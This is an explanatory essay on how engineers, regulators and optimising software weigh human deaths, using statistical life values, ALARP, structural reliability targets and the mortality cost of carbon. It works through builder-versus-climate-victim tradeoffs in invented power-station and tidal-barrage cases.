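# Can machines make tradeoffs between human lives that people accept as morally right?

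## How engineers and governments put numbers on deaths

Many engineering and policy decisions expose some people to a risk of death so that others benefit. Engineers accept a small chance that a building will collapse because removing that chance would cost too much. Regulators decide how much an employer must spend to protect a worker, and governments weigh the cost of a pollution limit against the deaths it would prevent. People have made such decisions for generations using methods that turn risks of death into numbers, so software can now do much of the calculation. A program that searches for the best design or policy could in principle make the whole tradeoff. Whether people should accept its answer as morally right depends partly on the machine and partly on the numbers it is given.

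Suppose a company builds a large low-carbon power station, with 10,000 people on site for ten years. About two of them would die at recent British fatality rates, and about nine at the American rate. Suppose too that the station replaces an average American coal plant. By one published estimate, a single year of that plant's emissions causes about 900 deaths worldwide by 2100, so by a crude count the station's first week of running would prevent more deaths than its construction caused. Nobody can name the builders who will die, or the people who will live because the coal plant closed. The company could protect its builders better by spending more or building more slowly, but building more slowly would keep the coal plant running longer. The company has to decide how many builders' deaths are acceptable.

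### Statistical deaths and what they cost

The two builders are *statistical deaths*. A statistical death is one expected death spread over many people as small risks, with no victim known in advance. If 100,000 people each run a 1 in 100,000 risk, the group carries one statistical death, although the actual number may be none, one or several. (If the risks are independent, there is a better than one in three chance that nobody dies at all.)

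Economists put a price on statistical deaths with the *value of a statistical life*, or VSL: the money a society will spend on small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. If each of those 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove the 1 in 100,000 risk, then

$$\text{VSL} = \frac{\text{payment per person}}{\text{reduction in each person's risk}} = \frac{\$100}{1/100{,}000} = \$10 \text{ million}.$$

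The group has raised $10 million and avoided one expected death. Nobody in it has named a price for their own certain death, and most would refuse any sum. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is a rate of exchange between money and risk that holds only while the risks are small.

The evidence for the rate at which people trade money for risk comes largely from their behaviour. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people already consider safety when they choose jobs and buy products. If workers accept an extra yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for an extra $1,420 in pay, the implied value of a statistical life (VSL) is $14.2 million. This inference assumes that the workers know the risk and could have taken a safer job, which is doubtful for a labourer on a building site.

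That $14.2 million is the current American figure, set by the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and real incomes. It applies to analyses with a base year of 2025; the figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. In Britain, *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the cost to society of one fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of that is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is for lost output, insurance, administration and similar costs. The two governments do not measure quite the same thing, but the American figure is more than four times the British one at any recent exchange rate. A safety measure that passes a cost-benefit test in the United States could easily fail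 one in Britain.

Officials also change these numbers for reasons that have little to do with new evidence about risk. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission began counting a child's death at twice the adult value, which raised the figure for a minor to as much as about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Commission withdrew the policy on 24 February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it cited the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the Commission in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach.

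In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the deaths its rules avoid by cutting fine particles and ozone, because it considered its past valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, told critics that it would still consider lives saved, but Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution's health impacts dropped from EPA assessments* found no analysis of health benefits in the power-plant rule that introduced the change. The agency still makes a tradeoff without a money value, because any limit above zero pollution allows some deaths and the choice of limit determines how many.

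### The scales in *Edwards v National Coal Board*

A plain cost-benefit test recommends a safety measure when its benefit exceeds its cost. British law requires more of employers. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* quotes the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which obliges employers to reduce risks to employees and others "so far as reasonably practicable". Risk specialists usually use the term ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and HSE applies the same tests to both.

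The phrase gets its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine's owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith pictured a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and, on the other, the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The test favours the worker, because the owner may leave the risk alone only by proving "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

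The employer estimates how many deaths and injuries a measure would avoid and what it would cost, then subtracts from the cost any savings the measure brings, such as lower plant replacement costs. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for the directorate that oversaw hazardous installations, compares this net cost with the benefit. Suppose a measure would cut the expected deaths on a site by 0.1, a benefit of £226,400 at HSE's own value. If the measure costs £400,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the cost is less than twice the benefit, and an employer would struggle to call that grossly disproportionate. At £20 million, nearly ninety times the benefit, the employer can decline the measure. The duty ends somewhere between these two costs, and no statute sets the point. HSE (2025) insists that the disproportion must always be gross, but its guidelines do not define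 "gross".

The case is also a weaker foundation than its fame suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a safety magazine, notes that Edwards was a personal-injury claim rather than a prosecution, and that it came 25 years before the 1974 Act. More important for the power station, the test weighs the worker's risk against the owner's sacrifice, and it has no obvious place for strangers whom the finished project will save.

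### What designers owe to builders and occupants

Design decisions determine many of the risks on a construction site before a contractor arrives, so the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 give designers in Great Britain their own duty. Architects and engineers must eliminate foreseeable risks to the people who will build, maintain, clean or use the structure, so far as is reasonably practicable. They must reduce or control the risks that remain, and pass on information about them. A designer can specify a roof parapet high enough to stop a fall, or a frame that workers bolt together on the ground before a crane lifts it. Because the regulations use the phrase "reasonably practicable", the test from the mining case applies to designers too. They may leave a risk in place only if the money, time or trouble needed to remove it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk,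 and "grossly" is again left undefined.

Engineers handle the occupants' risk in a different way. A design code sets a *target reliability*, the highest yearly probability of structural failure that it accepts. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international body that publishes a model code for design under uncertainty, expresses the target as a reliability index β, where

$$P_F = \Phi(-\beta)$$

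and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Roughly, β counts the standard deviations between the structure's expected margin of strength and the point of failure. JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives the following yearly failure probabilities.

| Relative cost of making the structure safer | Minor consequences (farm buildings, masts) | Moderate consequences (offices, flats) | Large consequences (hospitals, main bridges) |
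|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Normal | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Small | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The most common case is an ordinary office or block of flats, with a target failure probability of 1 in 100,000 a year (β = 4.2). If its collapse would kill fifty people, that amounts to 0.0005 statistical deaths a year. For the same consequences, JCSS accepts a failure probability up to a hundred times higher where safety is expensive than where it is cheap. It also recommends lower reliability targets for existing structures, because strengthening an existing building usually costs more than strengthening the design of a new one.

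Adding material in the right places reduces the expected loss, so JCSS treats the target as something to optimise. It concedes that the optimum becomes controversial when loss of life is a large part of the loss. Engineers then fall back on the cost per life saved, or on the Life Quality Index, a formula that uses income and life expectancy to estimate how much a society should spend on safety. The targets assume a competent design and a building that matches it. They leave out human error, so 1 in 100,000 is not an estimate of how often real offices collapse.

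### How many builders die

Official statistics give a fair idea of how many workers might die building the power station. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) counts 25 construction workers among the 126 people who died in accidents at work in the year to March 2026, a provisional figure. Clark, in *Construction deaths halve in two years*, gives the construction rate for that year as 1.23 deaths per 100,000 workers, compared with 0.37 for all industries, and notes that deaths fell from 51 two years earlier. One good year is weak evidence that the industry has become safer, because the average over the past five years is 37 and chance alone would move a count of that size by about six in either direction. The five-year rate is a better guide for planning a long project, and HSE's *Construction statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025) puts it at 1.92 per 100,000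 for the period to March 2025. Falls from a height cause over half of the deaths, which is why the designer's parapet matters.

American construction sites look far deadlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) recorded 5,070 deaths at work. Construction Dive, a trade publication, reports from the same census that 1,034 of them were in the construction industry, or 9.2 per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers. But the two countries count differently. The American total includes road crashes, killings, suicides and drug overdoses at work, while Britain leaves out road accidents and most deaths from natural causes. Excluding every American construction death classed as transport, violence or harmful exposure leaves about 557, or roughly five per 100,000. That narrows the gap with Britain considerably but does not close it, even though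 it excludes too many deaths, since some of those workers died under vehicles on site.

Accident counts miss most of the harm. A study that HSE cites attributed around 3,500 cancer deaths in 2005 to past work in construction, nearly a hundred times the number of people who now die in construction accidents each year. Asbestos caused about 70% of those cancer deaths, and builders no longer install it. The remaining thousand or so, from silica dust, sunlight and other exposures, would still far outnumber deaths from falls. They also reflect conditions on sites decades ago, so nobody knows how many cancer deaths today's sites will cause. A planner who uses only accident rates for the power station will get a precise figure of about two deaths, which is very probably too low.

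### The mortality cost of carbon

The planner needs the *mortality cost of carbon* to estimate how many lives the station saves. This is the estimated number of extra deaths caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Bressler (2021) introduced the measure in *The mortality cost of carbon*. He started with DICE-2016, the economist William Nordhaus's model of how the world economy and the climate are linked, and added the effect of temperature on the death rate.

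To build that link Bressler surveyed 100 studies of climate and mortality and kept three that came reasonably close to meeting his five criteria, which included global coverage and an allowance for people adapting to the heat. Through their projections he fitted a curve, δ(T) = β₁T + β₂T², where T is the warming since preindustrial times, δ is the proportional rise in the death rate and the two βs are fitted coefficients (unrelated to the engineers' reliability index). At 4.1 °C of warming the rise is 3.8%. The curve bends upwards, so each further degree kills more people than the last. He then added one tonne of emissions in 2020 and summed the consequences year by year:

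$$\text{MCC} = \sum_{t=2020}^{2100} \frac{\partial \delta(T_t)}{\partial T_t}\cdot\frac{\partial T_t}{\partial E_{2020}}\cdot L_t\, d_t$$

The first factor is the rise in the death rate from a little more warming, the second is the warming the extra tonne causes in year *t*, and *L* and *d* are the world's population and its ordinary death rate. Their product is the number of extra deaths in that year.

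The central estimate is 226 deaths per million tonnes, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, which Bressler estimates is what three and a half average Americans emit in their lifetimes. Most of the deaths come late, with about five of the 226 between 2046 and 2050 and about forty between 2096 and 2100, when the modelled world is hottest. The figure therefore depends heavily on everyone else's emissions. It assumes that warming reaches 4.1 °C by 2100, and it drops to 107 if warming is held to 2.4 °C.

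Neither number shows how wide the uncertainty is. Bressler's range on the hotter path runs from −171 to 678 deaths per million tonnes, and its ends lie roughly outside the 10th and 90th percentiles of the underlying projections. A negative value means that warming would prevent more deaths from cold than it causes from heat, so at the low end, closing the coal plant would increase deaths. The three studies also have gaps. One covers only heat, and another covers about 40% of the world's population and doesn't account for people adapting. When Bressler left out each in turn, the central figure rose slightly, to 238 and 271.

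The measure counts only deaths from temperature. It leaves out deaths from floods, hunger, infectious disease and war, as well as the lives saved when a coal plant closes and stops putting soot into the air. Bressler thinks these omissions probably make his figure too low. In 2025, ProPublica and the Guardian used the measure to attribute up to 1.3 million future deaths to the Trump administration's climate policies, and the EPA called it "an exercise in moral posturing, not rigorous science". That is a poor description of a peer-reviewed paper that reports its own error range, but the agency also objected to the long extrapolation, and that complaint has some merit. Later estimates include a working paper in which Bressler divides the deaths by country. He expects the United States to suffer at most 1% of them and Niger, with 0.3% of the world's people, to suffer 4%.

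Bressler reports deaths without discounting them or converting them into money, because the monetary figure depends heavily on how lives are valued. Multiplying 226 deaths per million tonnes by the American VSL gives a cost in lives of about $3,200 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Using HSE's figure gives about £510. The Climate Impact Lab, a research group whose work supplied one of Bressler's three studies, put the mortality cost of a tonne at $38 when it valued lost years of life and let the value rise with regional income. When it gave every life the same value, the cost was $149. Both estimates used the same physical forecast, but the lower one counted an old person's death for less than a young person's, and a death in a poor region for less than one in a rich region.

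### What an optimiser does with the numbers

An *optimiser* is a system that searches for the option that scores best on a stated objective, within stated constraints. In symbols, it looks for the option *x* that minimises *f(x)* subject to *g(x)* ≤ *c*. For a steel frame, *x* might be the size of every beam, *f* the cost, and *g* the yearly probability of collapse, with *c* set at 1 in 100,000. The optimiser could try every combination, or start from one design and keep any changes that improve the score. It does not need to understand what a beam or a death is.

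The optimiser's choice therefore depends on what people write into *f*, *g* and *c*. Suppose the objective for the power station is to minimise total expected deaths among builders and climate victims. On Bressler's central figure, finishing one month early avoids about 75 deaths. An optimiser would accept a rushed schedule that raised the builders' expected deaths from two to six, because the total would still fall by more than 70. Adding a limit on each builder's yearly risk would rule out the rushed schedule. If the objective is measured in money, with each death priced at the VSL, the answer also depends on which country's VSL is used. An optimiser that has to respect ALARP needs a number for "gross", which neither HSE nor the courts have supplied.

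*AI and Process Safety Ethics*, a PSM Report newsletter article on chemical and industrial plants, discusses the consequence matrix, a grid that safety teams use to rank hazards. In a typical grid, the worst row puts a fatality beside a financial loss of $10 million or more. The article concludes that the grid prices a human life at $10 million. That reads too much into the grid, which only places both outcomes in the same top category. An automated system would still need explicit weights and limits before it could start, whereas a team of people can leave the comparison vague and overrule the grid when its answer seems wrong.

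Surveys and experiments can show whether people approve of the plan an optimiser gives a company, which is a question of *acceptance*. No survey can settle whether the plan is right, a question of *correctness*, because majorities have approved of terrible things and objected to good ones. The two are easy to confuse when using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which measures what people will accept, in wages or prices, for small risks to themselves. A roofer who takes an extra $1,420 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death has shown that the bargain is acceptable to him, at that wage and given the other jobs open to him. His choice doesn't show whether a company may impose the same risk on him for the sake of people in Niger.

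## The case for counting every expected death and choosing the smallest total

One answer is that the company may impose the risk if fewer people die as a result. This answer depends on *aggregation*, which means adding up benefits and harms to different people to decide what to do. The simplest version is to estimate how many people will die under each option and choose the one with the smallest total. A roofer who falls from the power station counts as one death, and so does a farmer in Niger who dies in a heatwave in 2090 because the coal plant stayed open.

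People who defend this rule usually start from equality. Being on the company's payroll doesn't make the roofer's life worth more than the farmer's. The economist John Harsanyi made this idea more precise in the 1950s by asking what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Somebody who might turn out to be the roofer or the farmer, and who cares only about staying alive, would pick the option with the fewest deaths out of self-interest, because it gives her the best chance of surviving.

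Defenders also argue that refusing to count deaths doesn't avoid the tradeoff. If the company declines to compare deaths on its site with deaths from coal, it still has to pick an opening date, and that date affects both death tolls. The Environmental Protection Agency faces the same problem when it sets limits on soot.

Critics can also check a written sum, especially one counted in deaths. Pearce and Parncutt (2023), in *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*, take up the philosopher John Nolt's argument that official bodies should regularly express climate harm in casualties, because everyone understands casualties and economic measures tend to hide their moral weight. They discuss a "1,000-ton rule", by which burning 1,000 tonnes of carbon causes one death. Burning that much carbon produces about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to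 Carbon Independent's *Mortality and other costs of climate change*, so the rule implies about 270 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Bressler's central estimate is 226 deaths per million tonnes. Both figures have wide margins of error, so their closeness may be partly luck.

A count of deaths gives every death the same weight, whereas a monetary total depends on how each death is valued. *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025) prices a tonne of carbon dioxide in four ways, using the same forecast of deaths each time. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 method, which values a death in proportion to the income of the country where it happens, gives $237. Valuing every life at the global average gives $380, and two methods that give extra weight to losses among the poor give $3,567 and $11,839. The range is so wide because 83% of the deaths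 fall in low and lower-middle-income countries. A reader who sees only a price per tonne can't tell how many people die.

A count of deaths also hides how many years each person loses. A roofer of 35 loses far more than a man of 88 with a weak heart, and aggregationists disagree about whether to count lives or years of life. It is also hard to persuade people to give foreigners' lives equal weight. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, has argued for decades that distance makes no moral difference. Yet in *The ethics of carbon pricing*, Singer (2025) allows that politicians may do better for now to talk about the damage to their own citizens. He is judging what people will accept, which leaves open whether equal weight is correct.

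### Trading income for years of life

Structural engineers already have a formula that weighs lives against money for the people inside a building. It is the Life Quality Index (LQI), which Mahesh Pandey and Jatin Nathwani introduced in the 1990s. Knibbe, Steenbergen and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Life Quality Index as indicator for Social Life Cycle Assessment*, give its usual form:

$$L = G^q E$$

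Here *G* is a country's yearly income per person, *E* is its life expectancy, and *q* sets how much income matters compared with time. The only meaningful thing about *L* is whether a decision raises or lowers it.

The value of *q* comes from how much people work. Let *w* be the fraction of a lifetime that a person spends working. If income rises in proportion to *w*, and the time left to enjoy it is proportional to 1 − *w*, then someone choosing the best mixture will maximise $w^q(1-w)$. The best choice satisfies

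$$q = \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

Somebody who works for a sixth of her life, counting childhood, sleep and retirement, has *q* = 0.2.

For small changes, the formula becomes

$$\frac{dL}{L} = q\,\frac{dG}{G} + \frac{dE}{E},$$

and the *net benefit criterion* approves a safety measure when the result is positive. At *q* = 0.2, losing 5% of income lowers *L* by 1%, so a 1% gain in life expectancy exactly offsets it. In a country where people live to 80, that means giving up a twentieth of income for about ten more months of life.

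Rearranging the criterion gives the amount a society should spend to save one statistical life, $(G/q)\,C_x$, where $C_x$ converts a fall in the death rate into a proportional rise in life expectancy. For the Netherlands, Knibbe and colleagues use *G* = €60,000, *q* = 0.1 and $C_x$ = 11, which gives €6.6 million. This works like a value of a statistical life (VSL), but it comes from national statistics instead of the wages of people in dangerous jobs. It has a similar weakness, because the derivation assumes that people choose how much of their lives to spend working, and most employees have only limited control over their hours. Doubling *q* to 0.2 would halve the amount to €3.3 million.

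ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, uses this price to limit how likely a structure may be to fail. Let *x* measure strength, such as the size of a beam. One more unit of *x* costs $C_1$ when the structure goes up, and again whenever somebody replaces it. The whole cost is $C_1(1+\omega/\gamma)$, where ω is the yearly rate at which structures become obsolete and γ is the discount rate. The extra strength lowers the yearly failure probability $P_f$. If a failure kills $N_f$ people on average, the discounted number of deaths avoided is $-\frac{dP_f}{dx}\cdot\frac{N_f}{\gamma}$. The designer must keep adding strength for as long as those lives, at the price above, are worth more than the extra cost. She may stop when

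$$-\frac{dP_f}{dx} \le \frac{C_1(\gamma+\omega)}{\frac{G}{q}\,C_x N_f}.$$

Each extra unit of strength does less good than the one before, so the left side of the inequality shrinks as the structure gets stronger. The inequality therefore sets a minimum acceptable strength, and so a maximum acceptable failure probability.

Knibbe and colleagues apply this to an invented five-metre steel beam in a Dutch office, whose failure would kill 0.01 people on average. The beam with the lowest lifetime cost comes to €508 and has a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 450. The weakest beam that the LQI allows costs €625 and has a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 77,000, close to the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's target for ordinary offices. In this case, putting a price on life protects the people under the beam, because an optimiser that counted only the owner's costs would choose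 the cheapest beam, saving €117 but making failure about 170 times as likely.

The formula does not count every death equally, though, because dividing by γ discounts lives along with money. At the 3% rate in the example, a death fifty years from now counts for less than a quarter of a death today. This discounting makes little difference when comparing two beams in the same office, but a large one when most of the deaths would come late in the century.

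### Whom the designer has to protect

The limit in ISO 2394 covers people whom a collapse would kill, but not people who die because making the extra steel warmed the climate. Will Arnold thinks a designer owes safety to both groups. In KISTERS's interview *Will Arnold, Head of Climate Action, The Institution of Structural Engineers* (2023), he said that the institution had concluded in 2019 that safety and sustainability are "essentially the same thing". He argued that engineers do harm in both cases, and that the only difference is whether they do it quickly or slowly. Ibell and Norman (2025), in *Grounding carbon emissions in ethics*, likewise urge structural engineers to consider the human impact of their buildings' emissions as deaths from climate change increase.

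STRUCTURE magazine (2022) reports that many structural engineers see their job more narrowly and would leave sustainability to the architect or the systems engineers while they focus on keeping the building safe. The magazine contrasts this view with the American Society of Civil Engineers' code of ethics, which includes a duty to "mitigate adverse societal, environmental, and economic effects". That duty is weaker than the duty to stop a building from falling down, so the code only partly supports Arnold. His own institution goes further and now requires candidates for chartered status to understand carbon emissions and design for them. According to a message from IStructE, its president, Brian Uy, wants carbon reporting to become "as routine as structural safety checks".

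Surplus steel can cause as many expected deaths as the risk of collapse, which supports Arnold's case. *The structural engineer's responsibility in this climate emergency* (Arnold, 2020) describes a shopping centre with a 455-tonne steel frame whose members use 60% to 90% of their capacity. Resizing them to use 85% to 100% removes 15% of the steel and saves 110 tonnes of carbon. On Bressler's central figure, that prevents about 0.025 deaths. An office whose collapse would kill fifty people, and which just meets the target of a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapse a year, also carries about 0.025 expected deaths over fifty years. Engineers work hard to control the risk of collapse. If every expected death counts equally, the surplus steel deserves comparable attention.

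But the resized frame has less strength in reserve, so it may satisfy the code and still be more likely to fail than the heavier one. Arnold told KISTERS that "a structure is either safe or it's not", and that adding more material than safety requires is no answer to a harsher climate. On the LQI's account, there is no such line between safe and unsafe, because every extra kilogram of steel in the right place slightly lowers the probability of failure. A designer who accepts Arnold's wider duty therefore has to ask how much extra risk of collapse is acceptable for each tonne of carbon saved.

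### Fifteen thousand deaths a year

*Renewing the World, Without Costing the Planet*, an Engineering Matters podcast episode with Arnold as a guest, estimates how many deaths the wider duty involves. Its summary multiplies a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of 150,000 deaths a year from climate change by 10%, the share of emissions it gives for *embodied carbon* (the greenhouse gases emitted in making, building, maintaining and removing structures). The result is 15,000 deaths a year that "could be attributed to poor design".

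The WHO figure dates from 2003, though the podcast presents it as current. The WHO later put the number at about 166,000, and both estimates were almost certainly too low, according to E&E News' *People are dying from climate change. But how many?*. Researchers are preparing a replacement, but the early work is still in use. Colin Carlson of Georgetown University extrapolated from it to estimate that climate change had killed about 4 million people since 2000, as Grist's *Climate change has killed 4 million people since 2000* explains.

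Newer studies don't yet fill the gap. *Health losses attributed to anthropogenic climate change* (Carlson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) finds that researchers have concentrated on rich countries, and mostly on heat and extreme weather. *Annual heat-related deaths surge to 546 000 in the last decade*, a release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives an average of 546,000 heat deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, but that includes people whom heat would have killed without global warming. It also reports that the heat death rate has risen 23% since the 1990s. If warming caused all of that rise, it would account for about 100,000 of the yearly deaths. Ageing populations probably caused some of the rise, but climate change also kills in ways other than heat.

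The 10% is also uncertain. Arnold told KISTERS that structural materials cause 10 to 12% of global emissions. *On CO2 efficiency and trade-offs between safety and sustainability* (Liu, Olesen and colleagues, 2024), a study of a concrete bridge, puts embodied emissions from construction at nearly 20%. Using that share would double the answer to 30,000.

A bigger problem is multiplying present deaths by construction's share of present emissions. People dying from climate change this year are dying from warming caused by more than a century of emissions, most of which today's designers had nothing to do with. The carbon from this year's buildings will cause nearly all of its deaths later. The mismatch is large, because on Bressler's hotter path climate change kills 4.6 million people a year by the end of the century, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. That is about thirty times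 the WHO's figure.

A better calculation multiplies a year's embodied emissions by the mortality cost of carbon. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a tenth of that is 4 billion tonnes. At 226 deaths per million tonnes, one year's construction would cause about 900,000 deaths by 2100. Bressler's newer estimate is one death for every 7,309 tonnes, or about 137 per million. It counts deaths to the year 2300 and allows for people becoming less vulnerable to heat as they grow richer. At that rate the total is about 550,000 deaths, so 15,000 looks far too low on either estimate.

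Poor design also can't be responsible for all of these deaths, because even a well-designed hospital needs steel and concrete. If better design could remove 15% of the emissions, as in Arnold's steel frame, about 135,000 of the 900,000 deaths would be avoidable. That figure is rough and carries all the uncertainty in Bressler's estimate. The podcast's sum at least shows the merit of stating a calculation openly, since anyone who sees the faulty step can replace it.

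### Adding climate deaths to the formula

If a designer's duty reaches the victims of emissions, the LQI ought to count them. Michael Havbro Faber, an engineer at Aalborg University, has developed a version that does so with Min Liu and Dagang Lu of Harbin Institute of Technology. Faber (2024), in *Decision Making for Sustainable Construction*, a talk for the fiftieth anniversary of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, calls it the climate-adjusted LQI. The ordinary LQI counts the change in deaths from structural failure. The adjusted version uses

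$$dm = dm_s + dm_c,$$

where $dm_s$ is the change in deaths from collapse and $dm_c$ is the change in deaths from emissions. The second term is the extra carbon multiplied by the number of deaths per tonne. Making a beam stronger usually reduces $dm_s$ and increases $dm_c$, so the formula no longer gives the designer credit for every life saved inside the building without subtracting the lives lost outside it.

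Knibbe and colleagues expected that counting emissions could raise the acceptable failure probability. Arnold's article gives a typical figure of 2.3 kg of emissions per kilogram of steel in Britain. At Bressler's central rate and €6.6 million a life, the climate deaths from a kilogram of steel are valued at about €3.40, while the steel itself costs €0.75. For Knibbe and colleagues' office beam, adding the €3.40 to the price of steel raises the highest acceptable failure probability from about 1 in 77,000 a year to about 1 in 14,000.

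That result counts a climate death in full no matter when it happens, but discounts deaths from collapse at 3%. If the designer discounts climate deaths too, and takes sixty years as a typical delay, the limit moves only to about 1 in 43,000. Discounting climate deaths therefore changes how often the beam may fail by a factor of three.

The comparison can also be made in deaths alone, without money. Suppose a builder adds a kilogram of steel to each of a million beams that are already at the original LQI limit. The extra 1,000 tonnes of steel would prevent about 0.29 deaths from collapse over fifty years and cause about 0.52 deaths from warming. Someone who wants the fewest total deaths should leave it out. With Bressler's newer estimate, the deaths from warming fall to about 0.31, nearly equal to the deaths prevented. A single beam in an invented office is a poor guide to real buildings,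 but the example shows that deaths from warming can be large enough in number to change a design.

In *On CO2 Efficiency and Trade-Offs Between Sustainability, Safety, Economy and Resilience* (2024), Liu, Lu and Faber apply similar thinking to a whole road network. In Faber's slides, the planner chooses the yearly failure probability, the spending on maintenance and the total investment. Strategies with about the same economic output can have very different emissions, so a planner may be able to save lives by cutting emissions with little loss of economic output.

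The adjusted formula raises a problem that the original mostly avoids. The LQI's price for a life rises with national income, so a rich country must build more safely than a poor one. That is defensible when each country pays for its own safety. But the extra steel in a Dutch beam protects Dutch office workers, while its emissions mostly kill people in poorer countries. If the formula values each death according to local income, an office worker in a country with an income of €60,000 a head counts for thirty times as much as a farmer in a country with €2,000, other things being equal. Using one price for both counts every death equally, but that price no longer reflects what each country can afford.

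Faber puts the social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide at around $100 to $500. If deaths made up all of that cost, his range would imply a value of about $0.4 million to $2.2 million for each of Bressler's deaths, well below the €6.6 million for a Dutch life. His last slide before the references, headed "Climate justness?", shows several countries, each with its own LQI, connected to one global climate. On it he writes that engineers face "a very substantial ethical problem that must be resolved". The formula does not resolve this problem, and he sees it as engineers' responsibility to highlight it and help inform decisions.

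### Six months on a tidal barrage

An invented tidal barrage shows how the rule works when builders and climate victims are in the same sum. Suppose 10,000 people work on it for eight years, at two deaths per 100,000 workers a year:

$$10{,}000 \times 8 \times \frac{2}{100{,}000} = 1.6 \text{ expected deaths.}$$

Once open, the barrage replaces fossil-fuel power and avoids a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At Bressler's central rate, that prevents about 226 deaths a year. The barrage makes up for the expected deaths on site in less than three days, so on this count building it is an easy choice. To a planner who cared only about the total, its concrete and steel would matter much more than the deaths on site. If making them emitted two million tonnes, that would cause about 452 deaths, and the barrage would have to run for two years to make up for them.

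The choice becomes hard when the safety manager proposes a slower schedule, with less night work and fewer crews working above one another. It would halve the builders' expected deaths, saving 0.8 lives, but open the barrage six months late. If the half-year's carbon savings are lost for good, the delay adds 0.5 million tonnes to the atmosphere and causes about 113 deaths. The slower schedule then fails the rule, because it causes about 140 times as many deaths as it prevents.

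The margin is large enough that most doubts about the inputs don't change the result. On Bressler's figures, holding warming to 2.4 °C would roughly halve the 113 deaths. *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change*, the Climate Impact Lab's study, shows a similar drop, with the mortality damage from a tonne falling from $36.6 under high emissions to $17.1 under moderate ones. Bressler's newer rate gives about 68 deaths, or about 197 if people remain as vulnerable to heat as they are now. The slower schedule also does worse when we count years of life. If each builder loses forty years and each climate victim loses only one, the delay saves 32 years and loses 113. The result does not hold at the negative end of Bressler's range, where the delay saves the lives of both builders and climate victims.

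It can also fail because of how the barrage's closing date is set. If the barrage must close on a fixed date, such as the end of its licence, the savings lost by opening late are lost for good. But if it will run for 120 years whenever it opens, opening late moves every year's savings back by six months, and the half-million tonnes it fails to avoid at the start are avoided at the end. If a tonne avoided then saves as many lives as a tonne avoided now, the delay causes no extra deaths overall and prevents 0.8 expected deaths among the builders, so the rule that counted against the slower schedule now favours it.

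| Share of the lost benefit recovered at the end | Climate deaths from the delay | Builders' deaths avoided | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 113 | 0.8 | About 112 more deaths |
| Half | 56.5 | 0.8 | About 56 more deaths |
| 99.3% | 0.8 | 0.8 | No change |
| All | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 fewer deaths |

The delay is worthwhile only if the late savings do more than 99.3% as much good as the early ones, which seems unlikely. By the middle of the next century the barrage may be replacing other clean power, in which case its last six months would avoid no emissions. People may also be richer and better protected from heat. But if the world is much hotter by then, avoiding a tonne of emissions could save more lives than it would now. The answer also depends on how far ahead the analyst counts. Bressler's 2021 estimate ends in 2100, so an optimiser using it would give savings in the 2150s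 no value and reject the delay, while one with a longer horizon might accept it.

Even a full recovery would save different people. The extra carbon dioxide would warm the planet for 120 years before the late savings began to cancel it, and in Bressler's newer model half the deaths caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide occur within a century. Those people would die because the barrage opened late, and others, mostly born long afterwards, would live instead, but the total would be the same, so someone who looks only at the total has no reason to object.

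A sensible company would first look for ways to spend money on protecting its builders without delaying the opening. At the Health and Safety Executive's value for a fatal injury, 113 deaths come to about £256 million. If the protection worked as well as a delay and cost less than that, it would be a better use of the money.

The same arithmetic can also justify more deaths among builders, as it did for the power station's rushed schedule. Opening the barrage six months early would save 113 lives, so the rule would allow a schedule that killed up to 112 more builders. An aggregationist can reply that such a site would soon have no workers, or that the public would turn against every later barrage, and these effects do belong in the total. But if the deaths somehow had no such effects, a consistent aggregationist would still have to approve the rushed schedule.

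## The case that some deaths may not be traded for a larger benefit

A builder who dies on the rushed schedule has an obvious complaint, because opening the barrage early saves 113 other people and he gets none of their extra years. The philosopher John Rawls argued that utilitarians overlook this "separateness of persons". One person can sensibly accept a painful operation for a longer life because she will be there to enjoy it, but adding up deaths across a population treats its members as though they were a single patient.

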